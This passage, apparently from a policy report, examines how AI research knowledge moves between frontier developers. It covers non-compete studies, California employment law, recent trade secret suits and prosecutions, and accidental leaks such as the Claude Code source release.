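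But Californians outside the computer industry did not change jobs more often than people in other states, even though the same law covered them. Postrel's *In Silicon Valley, Job Hopping Contributes to Innovation* reports Rebitzer's explanation that frequent moves make sense only where nobody knows which technical approach will work. In that situation, it is worth running many experiments that fail and moving people quickly to whichever company succeeds. The study counted job changes but did not measure whether knowledge moved with the workers.

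A mistake by Michigan's legislature gave researchers a better test. Michigan had long refused to enforce non-competes, but in 1985 it passed an antitrust law that repealed the prohibition, apparently by accident. Marx, Strumsky and Fleming (2008), in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Noncompete Experiment*, used patent records to follow inventors from one employer to the next. They compared the change in Michigan with the change in states that still did not enforce non-competes:

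$$\text{effect}=(M_{\text{after}}-M_{\text{before}})-(C_{\text{after}}-C_{\text{before}})$$

$M$ is the rate at which inventors in Michigan changed employer and $C$ is the rate in the comparison states. Subtracting the change in $C$ from the change in $M$ removes any trend that affected all these states. Because nobody had campaigned for the change in the law, lawmakers were probably not responding to something already happening to inventors.

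Inventors' mobility in Michigan fell by about 8% relative to the other states. Marx and colleagues allowed for changes in the car industry, which dominated the state's economy, but they could not rule out every other local cause. Patent records show a move only if the inventor patents something at both companies, so the study missed people who changed jobs and then stopped patenting.

Michigan's change of law also led some knowledge workers to leave for states that did not enforce non-competes. This effect was strongest among those whose work was most influential.

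Others stayed in Michigan but changed fields. *Regional Technological Dynamism and Noncompete Clauses* (2016) found that technical professionals there became more likely to switch industries after 1985, and that those who switched earned less, probably because their skills were less useful in their new work.

The evidence above doesn't show whether non-competes raise or lower innovation, but Matthew Johnson, Michael Lipsitz and Alison Pei tested this in *Innovation and the Enforceability of Noncompete Agreements* (2023), using every change in state law on enforceability between 1991 and 2014. When a state made non-competes easier to enforce by an average amount, patenting, weighted by later citations, fell by 16% to 19% over the next ten years. Stricter enforcement could plausibly have had the opposite effect, because a company has less reason to pay for research or train its staff if a competitor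 can hire away the results. Listed companies did invest more when enforcement became easier, but they didn't produce more patented inventions as a result.

Patents can fall without any loss of invention, because a company that can stop its staff from leaving may prefer to keep its inventions secret. Johnson and colleagues argue that invention does fall, but patent counts cannot fully establish this. Balan (2021), an FTC employee writing in a personal capacity, reviewed the wider evidence and doubted that non-competes are beneficial enough for a ban to do major economic damage.

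### How much of this applies to frontier AI

The finding that non-competes reduce job moves probably applies to AI developers. Their researchers have scarce skills that several employers are eager to hire, and, as in the field Rebitzer describes, nobody knows which experiments will work. If California enforced non-competes, fewer researchers would move directly between its leading developers, and those who did would arrive with older knowledge.

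The findings on innovation are harder to apply to frontier AI developers. In Silicon Valley's earlier industries, an engineer could leave and start a company with modest funding. Few people who leave a frontier developer can afford the chips to do the same, so more of the benefit from their moves goes to established companies. Patent data are also a poor guide to innovation at companies that hide their best methods, and the studies cover hundreds of employers rather than the five or six frontier developers.

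The gains and losses in Gilson's argument also differ between companies. The developer with the best methods has the least to learn from recruits and the most to lose from each departure, so free movement may hurt it more than it helps. A leader that hires far more people than it loses, as Anthropic does, could still benefit overall. Google has close to the best position in the table, since it can hire freely in California while restricting its staff in London. Even so, Nolan reports that DeepMind's share of research and advanced-engineering hires across Europe, Africa and the Middle East fell from 49% in 2022–23 to 18.6% in 2025–26. The restrictions may have put some recruits off, though the data cannot show this.

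The worry that free movement of staff discourages investment looks weak in this industry. California's developers have raised and spent vast sums under a law that lets any researcher leave for a rival. Much of that money buys chips and data centres, which departing staff can't take with them. A developer might still hesitate over an expensive research project that yields one easily remembered idea, but total spending shows little sign of this.

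### What employers use instead

The main substitute is deferred equity. A company promises an employee shares that become theirs in instalments over several years, and anyone who leaves early gives up the rest. Employees lose these shares whether or not they join a competitor, which distinguishes deferred equity from the pension and profit-sharing plans that California courts struck down. Shares in a fast-growing private company can be worth far more than a salary, and Nolan notes that such packages can make early employees billionaires.

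However, equity only makes leaving more expensive. A rich competitor can pay a recruit for the shares they forfeit, and employees have less financial reason to stay as their shares vest and become easy to sell.

An employer could also pay a large bonus up front and demand it back if the recruit leaves. A California law, AB 692, restricts such "stay-or-pay" terms. It was due to cover contracts made from January 2026, but an amendment signed on 30 September 2026 suspended it for the whole year. According to GovBuddy's *AB 1697* (2026), the law now applies to contracts made from 1 January 2027. It bars employers from charging a worker for leaving, whether for training, visa costs or finding a replacement. An employer that breaks the law owes the worker their actual losses or $5,000, whichever is greater.

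Employers can still require recruits who leave early to repay a signing bonus, under certain conditions. The repayment terms must be in a separate agreement, and the recruit must have at least five business days to consult a lawyer. The amount owed must shrink over time, carry no interest and reach zero within two years. The employer must also offer to pay the bonus at the end of the repayment period instead, with nothing to repay. A developer can therefore use a large bonus to discourage someone from leaving for up to two years, which is a long time in AI research, but the recruit can always leave and return part of the money.

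Companies have less power to stop a departing leader from taking a team along. In 2018 a California appeals court struck down a clause that barred recruiters of travelling nurses from soliciting their former colleagues for at least a year. The state's Supreme Court had not ruled on such clauses by mid-2025, so an AI company would take a risk by relying on a contract that barred a senior researcher from recruiting former colleagues.

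Confidentiality agreements remain lawful and do not prevent anyone from changing jobs, but an employer cannot make one so broad that it works as a non-compete. In 2020 another appeals court rejected an agreement that permanently barred a securities trader from using his former employer's confidential information. The agreement defined that information so broadly that he said he could no longer work in the field.

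## What trade secret law can still stop

A California developer that cannot stop a researcher from joining a rival can still sue the researcher, the new employer or both over secrets the researcher takes along. Federal prosecutors can also bring criminal charges. In 2025 and 2026 xAI sued a former engineer and then OpenAI, Apple sued OpenAI, and a jury convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI secrets. The results differed widely, mostly because of what each side could prove.

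### What the owner has to prove

Most of these lawsuits rely on the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, a commentary by the Boston law firm Beck Reed Riden, the owner must show that it has a trade secret, that it took reasonable measures to protect it, and that the defendant acquired, disclosed or used it through improper means. Improper means include theft and breach of a duty of confidentiality but not reverse engineering or independent discovery, so a rival that finds the same training method through its own experiments has not violated the statute. The tests under California's Uniform Trade Secrets Act are nearly the same.

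A developer that takes security seriously can usually prove it took reasonable measures. xAI pointed to its confidentiality agreements, its monitoring of unusual downloads and the small number of people who could open the code for its chatbot, Grok. Departing employees also had to certify that they had returned or deleted everything confidential.

Courts increasingly expect a trade secret complaint to describe the secret precisely enough for the defendant to respond, so a developer can't simply claim that whatever happens inside its model is a secret. xAI's first complaint against OpenAI referred in general terms to code and infrastructure. Its second listed items such as Grok's method of splitting text into tokens, xAI's way of allocating chips, and the cabling and cooling of its data centres.

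Neither statute protects information that is well known in the field, or an employee's general knowledge, skill and experience, such as a researcher's sense of when a training run is going wrong. But the exact data mixture that a company found best after months of tests can be a trade secret. Memorising it instead of copying it makes no difference in principle, because the federal definition covers information "whether or how stored".

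Knowledge that a promising method fails is harder to classify. The drafters of the model act that California adopted said it could cover expensive research proving that a process doesn't work. But if a recruit steers a new employer away from a method that fails, the only result is that the new employer doesn't run an experiment, and the old employer is unlikely to hear about it.

### Why probable use is not enough in California

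The owner of a trade secret often strongly suspects that a former employee will reveal it, but has no evidence that they have. In some states, the owner can rely on the inevitable disclosure doctrine. This holds that someone who takes a sufficiently similar job at a competitor cannot help using what they know, so a court may intervene before they do. In the best-known example, *PepsiCo v. Redmond* (1995), a federal appeals court upheld an order that kept a PepsiCo manager out of a new job at Quaker Oats for several months.

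The doctrine would be very useful to AI developers, since a researcher who moves to a rival nearly always does similar work there, but California rejects it. In *Whyte v. Schlage Lock* (2002), a lock maker tried to stop a former sales executive from working for a competitor. The appeals court refused because the doctrine would turn an ordinary employment agreement into a non-compete, which section 16600 does not allow.

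Eight years later, in *Silvaco v. Intel*, another California appeals court held that merely possessing a trade secret is not misappropriation. Silvaco had sued Intel for running software that another company had allegedly built with Silvaco's code. The court compared Intel to someone who eats a pie without seeing the recipe.

The federal act has a similar limit. A judge may not use the act to stop someone from taking a job, and may place conditions on the job only on evidence of threatened misappropriation, not merely because of what the person knows. An owner in California therefore needs evidence that somebody did something with the secret.

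### xAI's case against Xuechen Li

xAI thought it had such evidence when it sued Xuechen Li, one of its former engineers, in August 2025. It alleged that Li had uploaded its entire source code to a personal cloud account around the time he accepted a job at OpenAI, then signed a certificate saying that he had kept nothing. It also alleged that he had admitted taking trade secrets.

On 2 September Judge Rita Lin granted a temporary restraining order that barred Li from any generative AI role at OpenAI, as Reuters' *Musk's xAI wins early order blocking engineer from sharing tech with OpenAI* (2025) reported. Li also had to hand over his devices and accounts so xAI could find and remove its files. OpenAI withdrew its offer, and Li never started work there.

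This attempt to contain a possible leak went well for xAI, which had its order within about five weeks of OpenAI offering Li the job on 28 July. California judges can grant such an order despite *Whyte* because the owner is complaining about copied files, not just about what an engineer remembers.

But xAI found it harder to learn what had happened to the files. According to Li's court filings, he was under criminal investigation, and FBI agents had searched his home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued, seizing phones, computers and notebooks. He invoked his constitutional right not to incriminate himself. Judge Lin required him to appear for questioning but let him refuse individual questions on that ground. A criminal investigation can deter other employees from copying files, but it also gives the person who knows most about a suspected theft a good reason to stay silent.

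### xAI's case against OpenAI

xAI sued OpenAI separately in September 2025. Eight of its engineers and executives had left in quick succession that summer, and xAI alleged that OpenAI had recruited them as part of a scheme to obtain its secrets. Two of them, including Li, had allegedly copied confidential files while exploring a move, and both had been in touch with the same OpenAI recruiter through an encrypted messaging app. OpenAI replied that its recruiting had been routine. xAI had objected to a cloud storage link that the recruiter sent, for example, but OpenAI said that the link led to a packet about employee benefits.

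Judge Lin dismissed the complaint on 24 February 2026. At this stage a judge assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks whether they would make a valid claim. Courthouse News Service's *OpenAI fends off xAi's claims of trade secret theft* (2026) reports that she found no allegations about "the conduct of OpenAI itself". xAI had described what its employees did before they changed jobs, but it had offered no facts to suggest that OpenAI encouraged them to take files or that they used the files at OpenAI.

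The allegations about the other six were weaker. Two had kept work chats on their own devices. One had tried and failed to open an xAI document about data centres after starting at OpenAI. xAI did not accuse two of the others of taking anything. Judge Lin was also concerned that if a company were liable for what recruits did before it employed them, it would run a legal risk whenever it hired someone who had improperly taken files from an earlier job.

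She gave xAI three weeks to file a better complaint. xAI asked for six months to investigate, but she refused, saying it should have investigated before suing, according to Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Denied Pause to Investigate in Tossed Suit Against OpenAI* (2026). The new complaint focused on how OpenAI had recruited Li. OpenAI had asked him about past projects to see where he would fit best, and he had given a presentation.

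On 15 June 2026 Judge Lin dismissed the case for good. xAI had not shown that Li revealed any trade secrets in the presentation, or that OpenAI induced him to, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* (2026). She wrote in the order that asking candidates about their previous work was "a routine part of the hiring process", as quoted in MLex's *Musk's xAI loses US trade secret case against OpenAI* (2026). If asking were enough to show inducement, employers could face liability every time they did it.

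xAI's early success against Li had made this case harder to win. Because he never worked at OpenAI, nobody could plausibly infer that he had used xAI's code there. Beck Reed Riden warns other owners about this conflict. An owner that acts at once may keep a secret from reaching a rival, but it then has little to complain of against the rival. If it waits for evidence of use, it may have a stronger claim and no secret left to protect. For a developer trying to preserve a lead, the early order is worth more, since damages paid years later would not restore the lead.

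The June decision matters more for algorithmic insights than for files. RAND's experts thought a person could pass on an insight in a 30-minute call, and a job interview lasts at least that long. An interviewer who asks for a confidential method is still inviting the candidate to break the law. But a candidate asked about their proudest achievement can reveal a lot without either side intending it, and the old employer will rarely find out.

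### Looking for a stolen method in a trained model

If xAI had got past this stage, it would have had to prove that OpenAI used its secrets. In many industries, an owner can see signs of use from outside. For example, a company's customers may start getting calls from a competitor that has hired its salesman. In a case brought by the software company Autodesk, a rival's product allegedly had the same peculiar bugs as Autodesk's, which could hardly have happened without copying. In another case, the defendant could not make a compact hose until it received the plaintiff's designs.

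A trained model gives fewer clues. Suppose a rival steals a recipe for choosing and ordering training data and uses it to train a model. The finished file contains only the final weights, and a different recipe might have produced similar scores, so an expert who tests the model can't tell which recipe the rival used. Stolen code for running a training cluster is even harder to detect, because it may make training cheaper without changing the model's answers.

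Beck Reed Riden connects this problem with developers' admissions that they don't understand how their models work. The connection seems looser than the firm suggests. To prove use, xAI would have needed OpenAI's code repositories, experiment logs and internal messages, not an explanation of how the models work. Those records show what engineers did whether or not anyone understands the result. The practical obstacle is that a plaintiff normally gets the other side's records only after its complaint survives a request to dismiss, and to survive, the complaint must already contain plausible facts about use.

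*WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019) offers a way around this obstacle. WeRide, a developer of self-driving cars, accused a former chief executive and a former head of hardware of copying its source code for a competitor called AllRide. WeRide could not compare the two companies' code. But AllRide publicly demonstrated advanced driving abilities ten weeks after one of the men left WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed them independently in that time. AllRide also mounted its radar at the front centre of the roof, as WeRide did, while most competitors put it elsewhere. The expert said WeRide's code would only be useful with the radar in that position. The court granted WeRide a preliminary injunction.

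The argument from speed can be written in terms of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{use}\mid\text{fast})}{P(\text{no use}\mid\text{fast})}=\frac{P(\text{use})}{P(\text{no use})}\times\frac{P(\text{fast}\mid\text{use})}{P(\text{fast}\mid\text{no use})}$$

The left side is the odds that the defendant used the secret, given how fast it developed its product. The first fraction on the right is the odds before considering the speed. The second is the probability of such speed with the secret divided by the probability without it. In WeRide's case, developing the product in ten weeks without the secret was close to impossible, so the second fraction's denominator was tiny and the odds of use rose sharply.

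Independent discovery is much more likely among frontier AI developers. Several companies release substantially better models every few months, and their researchers read the same papers and often have the same ideas. If a rival matched a secret method three months after hiring someone who knew it, a judge would have little reason to rule out independent rediscovery. A sudden match should be stronger evidence against a newcomer that catches up with the leaders despite having few staff and little computing power, but a senior researcher is less likely to join such a company than another frontier developer.

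### Apple's hardware secrets

Apple's case against OpenAI has progressed further than xAI's did, but it is about consumer devices rather than AI models. Apple sued in July 2026, naming OpenAI, its hardware subsidiary io Products and two former Apple employees who now work for OpenAI. The alleged secrets concern product design, manufacturing, components, testing and suppliers. In August, Apple alleged that at least 11 more former employees had kept or used its information, according to Law360's *Apple Says Even More OpenAI Workers Stole Trade Secrets*.

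Apple alleges some of what xAI's complaint lacked. It says its former employees used its information after they moved, drew on it when interviewing other Apple staff, and told recruits how to avoid scrutiny when leaving. OpenAI denies all of this, says it has no need for Apple's secrets, and accuses Apple of treating ordinary job interviews as theft, much as Judge Lin thought xAI had done.

Judge Edward Davila, who is hearing Apple's case, granted only part of Apple's request for evidence. On 13 October he ordered OpenAI to produce its guides and scripts for interviewing Apple candidates, along with copies of devices it had already collected. He refused a request for all of OpenAI's research documents on metal finishes, power management and batteries. He also found Apple's phrase "Apple Originated Information" too vague, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Ordered to Respond to Expedited Discovery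 in Apple Trade Secrets Suit* (2026).

The next day the judge said he was "highly likely" to bar OpenAI from using Apple's information, though he thought inspecting every device that might contain it would be too much. Claims Journal's *Apple-OpenAI Judge Says He's 'Likely' to Side With iPhone Maker* (2026) reports that hundreds of Apple employees had moved to OpenAI, and that Apple's lawyer said only a few were "bad apples". OpenAI's request to dismiss the case was still pending. *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets* (Levytam, 2026) reports that OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets and to make forensic copies of 14 employees' devices. On 28 October the judge ordered OpenAI to disclose more about its recruiting and its employees' use of devices, according to AppleInsider's *Judge grants yet more of Apple's requests for OpenAI information* (2026).

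OpenAI has made a similar accusation against Apple. It says a person who left Apple for OpenAI and later returned sent more than a hundred confidential files about an unreleased device to personal accounts and presented OpenAI's plans to Apple executives. Apple says it has found nothing to support this.

An injunction would let the hundreds of former Apple employees keep working at OpenAI but restrict what information they could use, and OpenAI would have to check that they complied. Compliance is easier to check for a drawing or a supplier's price list than for a remembered idea about training, so a victory for Apple would not show that an AI developer could win a case over an algorithmic insight.

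### The prosecution of Linwei Ding

Linwei Ding joined Google as a software engineer in 2019. Between May 2022 and April 2023 he uploaded more than 2,000 pages of confidential information to a personal cloud account, according to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*. The pages described Google's AI chips, the network cards that connect them and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. While still at Google, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of one Chinese startup and then founded another, Zhisuan. He told investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and adapting Google's designs. He downloaded the files to his own computer in December 2023 and resigned less than two weeks later.

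In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage, which requires intent or knowledge that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that in August Judge Vince Chhabria upheld the theft convictions but threw out the espionage counts, finding too little evidence that Ding intended or knew that his conduct would benefit China's government. Chhabria called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*.

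Each theft count carried up to ten years in prison. On 1 September, Ding received a total of one year minus a day in prison, two years of supervised release and an order to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution (Miller, 2026, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*). He is appealing. By comparison, a chemist convicted of economic espionage as well as trade secret offences over formulas for BPA-free coatings got 14 years in 2022.

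In October the State Department also imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, the Chinese investment firm MiraclePlus and three entities linked to it. Americans may no longer buy significant amounts of their shares or debt, according to China Money Network's *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (2026). The government can therefore pressure foreign companies that an American employer would struggle to sue.

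The case was slow by the standards of AI research. Prosecutors first charged Ding almost two years after he began copying files, and he was sentenced more than four years after he began. A prosecution this slow may discourage other engineers from copying files, but it cannot stop a rival from using files already copied while they are still valuable.

### Copied files and remembered ideas

Ding had to copy files because nobody could remember 2,000 pages about chips and networks. Copying left records of uploads and downloads that a jury could follow. The accusations against Li also start with an upload. Someone who remembers a single good idea leaves no such records, even though the idea may equally be a trade secret under the law.

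| What moves to the rival | Does trade secret law protect it? | What the owner might be able to prove |
|---|---|---|
| Copied weights, code or documents | Yes, if the owner guarded them | That the person copied them, from download records, cloud accounts and devices |
| A detailed method, remembered | Yes, in principle | That the rival used it, if a judge orders access to its code and messages |
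| The news that an approach works or fails | Sometimes | Very little, unless the rival's progress is implausibly fast |
| General skill and judgment | No | Nothing, since using them is lawful |

The law probably deters people who expect to stay in the industry from copying files fairly well. They risk prison, a lawsuit and the loss of the new job, and a well-known researcher can get a large offer without bringing any files. The new employer also has good reason to tell recruits to leave everything behind. If they do, the employer doesn't get a rival's model weights or entire training system, but it can still learn almost all of a compact insight from what they remember.

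Even a weak lawsuit may discourage some lawful job moves, because it is expensive to defend and can make a researcher's name public. OpenAI accused xAI of trying to "bully" former employees. The federal act lets a defendant recover legal fees if the trade secret's owner sued in bad faith, but judges seldom award them and usually require proof both that the claim was baseless and that the owner had an improper motive. A developer can therefore use trade secret suits to discourage employees from leaving, though much less reliably than with a non-compete.

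## Leaks through talk, the press and accidents

A secret can also reach a rival even if no one who knows it changes jobs. Researchers talk to friends at other companies, employees speak to journalists, and companies publish files by mistake. In conversation, a researcher can explain a simple method or reveal that it works. Journalists mostly learn about plans, quarrels and unreleased models. Files published by mistake can contain any kind of stored information, including code far too long to memorize.

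### Talk between companies

Buck Shlegeris, who drafted the Redwood Research post by Buck and Anders, works outside the AI companies but talks to their researchers all the time. Researchers he knows through AI safety usually tell him only what their employers would approve of. Others occasionally volunteer what seem to be important proprietary details. He also hears gossip about one company from friends at another, and he thinks some companies are good at tracking rumours about their competitors.

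This is one well-connected person's experience, but the experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted similarly worried that staff would let something slip in a conversation, at a social event or during a conference talk.

Gossip doesn't spread every secret, though. Buck and Anders know of relatively little that was common knowledge across the frontier companies but hidden from the public. They have also heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed its competitors already knew how to train models that reason in steps. If that's right, gossip had failed to spread even an idea that can be stated in one sentence. Such a mistake could also lead to leaks, since a researcher who thinks a friend already knows something has little reason to keep quiet about it.

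### The Navier–Stokes rumour

In September 2026 a rumour led OpenAI to spend heavily on one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, each worth $1 million. The problem is to determine whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a smooth flow to "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. Tristan Buckmaster, a mathematician at New York University, and Levent Alpöge, who works for Anthropic, had spent almost a year on closely related questions, including one about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity, a fluid's internal friction.

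The dates below come from Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026).

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 15 August | Buckmaster and Alpöge find a blowup in the Euler equations, using a smooth outside force |
| 28 August | OpenAI starts training a new internal model |
| 1 September | OpenAI hears that someone has solved two Millennium problems, and sets the model to work on all the open ones |
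| 5 September | OpenAI's agents finish a Navier–Stokes proof, about 88 hours after the first ones started |
| 6 September | OpenAI offers the pair a joint announcement, and learns that they have solved the Euler problem, not Navier–Stokes |

The two sides disagree about how much OpenAI learned from the pair's work. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that Buckmaster questioned whether OpenAI had rushed to pursue a research direction it heard about from them. Live Science attributes a stronger claim to him, that OpenAI adopted the method after hearing of their progress. But in his own statement, he wrote that he did not know what OpenAI's model had done and was not accusing anyone.

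His suspicion rests on the use of an outside force in OpenAI's proof. Two of the official problem's four versions allow a force to act on the fluid, but Buckmaster knew of almost nobody else who was attacking the problem that way, so hearing that OpenAI had done so was "a bright red flag".

OpenAI replied that neither its researchers nor its agents saw any of the pair's work before it was public. It said it had given the different versions of the problem to separate groups of agents, which would explain why some of them used a force without being tipped off. It also pointed out that its Euler result needs no outside force, unlike the pair's. This last point is weaker, because Buckmaster's suspicion was mainly about the route to Navier–Stokes.

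The approach was already public. Quanta Magazine reports that both teams relied heavily on a strategy developed by two mathematicians in Madrid, Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, so they could have found that strategy themselves. In August, only a small group of people knew that someone had made it work with a smooth force.

OpenAI might also have learned from the pair through Codex, its coding tool, where they had been putting their drafts. OpenAI said that it had accessed no specific user data to solve the problem. It thought it unlikely that anonymised data from their use had helped to improve its models, but could not rule it out. It later said that Buckmaster's prompts from the preceding two months, which would include the August breakthrough, could not have influenced the model. Anyone who does confidential work with a competitor's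 AI product has to rely on such assurances.

The dispute then turned to credit. Buckmaster says Sébastien Bubeck, who leads OpenAI's mathematics research, wanted Alpöge's name off a joint paper because he works for Anthropic. When Buckmaster threatened to go public, Bubeck allegedly asked why he would ruin his career. Bubeck called the allegations "false and inflammatory" and said he could not consider Alpöge an independent academic after learning that the pair had used Anthropic's models, according to Gizmodo's *The fight over OpenAI's math breakthrough*.

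The public evidence doesn't show that OpenAI received the pair's method. But OpenAI accepts that a rumour prompted its effort. The rumour, that the pair had solved two Millennium problems, was wrong. OpenAI's new model was also doing unusually well on tests, which gave the company another reason to try. It might have attempted the same problems a few weeks later without the rumour.

### Why it helps to know that something works

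A company deciding whether to attack a hard problem has to guess whether it can succeed. Let $p$ be the probability of success, $V$ the value of succeeding and $C$ the cost of trying. The attempt is worthwhile if

$$pV>C$$

OpenAI said that a customer would have paid about $15 million for a similar effort. Suppose a solution is worth $100 million to a company. If the company thinks it has a 5% chance of success, the attempt is worth $5 million on average, which is less than it would cost. If news of someone else's success raises that chance to 50%, the attempt is worth $50 million. The company then has a good reason to start, and to keep going after its first attempts fail, even though it has learned nothing about how to solve the problem.

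A rival that also hears which approach worked can skip the others. Suppose a team has $n$ equally promising approaches, only one of which works, and needs time $t$ to test each. If it tests them one after another, a tip saves it on average

$$\frac{n-1}{2}\,t$$

With five approaches and six weeks for each, that is 12 weeks.

A company with thousands of AI agents can test many approaches at once, as OpenAI did. A tip about the method therefore saves it computing power more than time, and news that a solution exists may be more valuable than the tip. In *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, Willison (2026) compares this with computer security, where a rumour of a flaw can now be enough for someone to set agents looking for it. The mathematician Terence Tao warned that researchers may stop sharing promising directions with anyone in response.

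Secrets about training AI models probably don't spread this fast. OpenAI's agents could check their proof by computer within a day. A developer that hears of a rival's better training method has to test it on its own chips, as it would after hiring someone who knew the method. A disappointing result may mean only that the developer got a detail wrong. The rumour could still save it months by helping it choose which experiments to run.

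### What journalists learn

Most disclosures to the press resemble the ones Mills reported, which were about unreleased models and the arguments over them. In April 2026 The Information, a technology news site, reported on a Meta memo confirming plans to cut 10% of the company's staff. In May it reported that Meta was building an AI agent called Hatch and an AI shopping tool. A competitor could use such stories to time a launch, or to approach engineers who expect to lose their jobs.

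News stories based on leaks seldom describe technical methods. Few readers would understand them, and a source who reveals one probably runs a greater legal risk than one who complains about management. When reporters revealed in November 2023 that OpenAI had a project called Q*, which led to its first reasoning model, they had its name and a hint of its abilities but not the training method.

A press story reaches every competitor at once, while a friend's remark may help only one. The story therefore does less to change how the leader's rivals rank against each other, but it can lead several of them to work on the same thing.

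### Accidental publication

On 26 March 2026 Fortune told Anthropic that anyone could read nearly 3,000 unpublished files from its website. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat*, traced the problem to the system Anthropic used to publish its blog. The system made every uploaded file public unless someone changed a setting, and staff had apparently forgotten to change it for some files. Anthropic blamed "human error" and closed access the same day. Fortune did not report when the exposure began.

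The files included a draft announcement of Claude Mythos. In it, Anthropic described the model as larger and more intelligent than its Opus models, with far higher scores in coding, academic reasoning and cybersecurity (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*). Anthropic also wrote that the model was expensive to run, and that organisations would get early access to strengthen their defences against AI-driven attacks. The company then confirmed that it was testing the model.

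The reports did not describe how Anthropic had trained Mythos. A rival could have learned from them that a bigger, more expensive model had succeeded, and begun preparing a response. But Anthropic announced a limited release less than four weeks later, so the rival would have gained little time.

The leak of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, was more useful. Part of the tool's ability comes from its harness, the software that gives the model instructions for using other programs and limits what it may do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count harnesses among inference insights, so the leak revealed know-how as well as news.

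At the end of March, Anthropic released a routine update that included a debugging file. The file contained a link to an archive of Claude Code's full source code on Anthropic's cloud storage, according to Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* (2026). Chaofan Shou, an intern at a startup, posted a download link by 4:23 am Eastern time on 31 March, as VentureBeat's *Claude Code's source code appears to have leaked* reported. The official copy seems to have stayed up for only hours. By the time Anthropic removed it, other people had copied the code more than 40,000 times, according to *Inside Claude Code*.

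Anthropic used copyright claims to remove more than 8,000 copies and adaptations of its leaked code from GitHub, a site where programmers share code. But The Decoder's *Anthropic's leaked AI coding tool has been cloned over 8,000 times* reported that one programmer had already used AI to rewrite the code in other programming languages, which kept it available. Copyright protects the text of a program but not the ideas in it, so a competitor's engineers could also study the design and write their own version.

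Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, reported that the leak did not include Claude's weights. The code showed how the tool directs a model, but not how to train one. Outside developers had already worked out parts of it from the released product, so Axios thought the main novelty was the list of unreleased features. These included an assistant that keeps working while the user is away, and a way for Claude to review its last session and apply the lessons in later ones. A rival with a good model could copy these ideas fairly quickly, but copying them would not fix a weak model.

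In April, OpenAI accidentally made several unreleased models available in its Codex app, according to The Information. Hours earlier, Anthropic had said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access to Mythos. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) describes a small group from a private online forum that reportedly gained access on the day Anthropic announced the limited release and kept using the model. People with such access can't copy the weights, but they can test what the model does and collect its answers for distillation.

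The best-known leak of weights happened in 2023. Meta announced a family of language models called LLaMA that February and offered the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted the weights on the message board 4chan as a torrent. Users download torrents from one another, so there was no central copy to delete. Meta asked websites to take copies down, but the files kept circulating. Within weeks, hobbyists were running the smaller models on laptops.

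Meta had already published a paper on LLaMA's design, so its main competitors learned little from the leak. Those who gained most could never have afforded to train such a model. Meta had also sent the weights to many people outside the company, which made a leak much more likely than it is for a withheld model. The LLaMA leak suggests that if a withheld model's weights got out, the developer could not get them back.

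### Whether companies can stop leaks

Companies can dismiss employees who leak. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed two researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for alleged leaking, though The Information could not establish what they had disclosed. In early 2026 it dismissed an employee for allegedly using confidential information on prediction markets, where people bet on future events (Bort, 2026, *OpenAI fires employee for using confidential info on prediction markets*). Such bets can reveal secrets. If someone suddenly bets a lot of money that a model will launch this week, anyone watching the prices may guess that the bettor has inside information.

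OpenAI also reportedly uses AI to find leakers. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the company's security team gives a news story to a version of ChatGPT that can search internal documents, Slack messages and email. The system looks for files or channels containing the published information and lists who had access to them. It is unclear whether OpenAI has caught anyone this way, and the tool evidently does not deter all leaks, since a person familiar with the matter disclosed it. The method should work well for a document that five people opened, but not for a memo sent to a thousand.

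A company can make leaks rarer and easier to trace by letting fewer people into a project. The Financial Times reported in 2025 that staff working on OpenAI's first reasoning model had to check that colleagues belonged to the project before discussing it in shared offices. OpenAI kept that model secret for about ten months, even though the press learned the project's name. This is probably the best evidence that restrictions can protect a method, but nobody knows how long the method would have stayed secret without them.

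Accidents should be easier to prevent, because a company can add an automatic check that blocks any release containing source code. But Anthropic exposed an early version of Claude Code's source in February 2025, and the larger leak followed 13 months later. Anthropic then said it was introducing measures to prevent another.

Conversation is harder to control. An employer can forbid researchers to discuss their work with friends at other companies, but Brass-Gershovich and colleagues conclude that technical measures alone cannot stop staff from accidentally revealing secrets.

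## What whistleblowers may reveal, and to whom

An employee who thinks an unreleased model is dangerous may want to report it without helping a competitor. Whistleblower law sometimes makes this possible by protecting people who report danger or illegal conduct to certain recipients, mostly government officials and managers at their own company. An official can investigate a hidden or misused model without learning how to build one. The law does not protect anyone who hands a training method to a rival.

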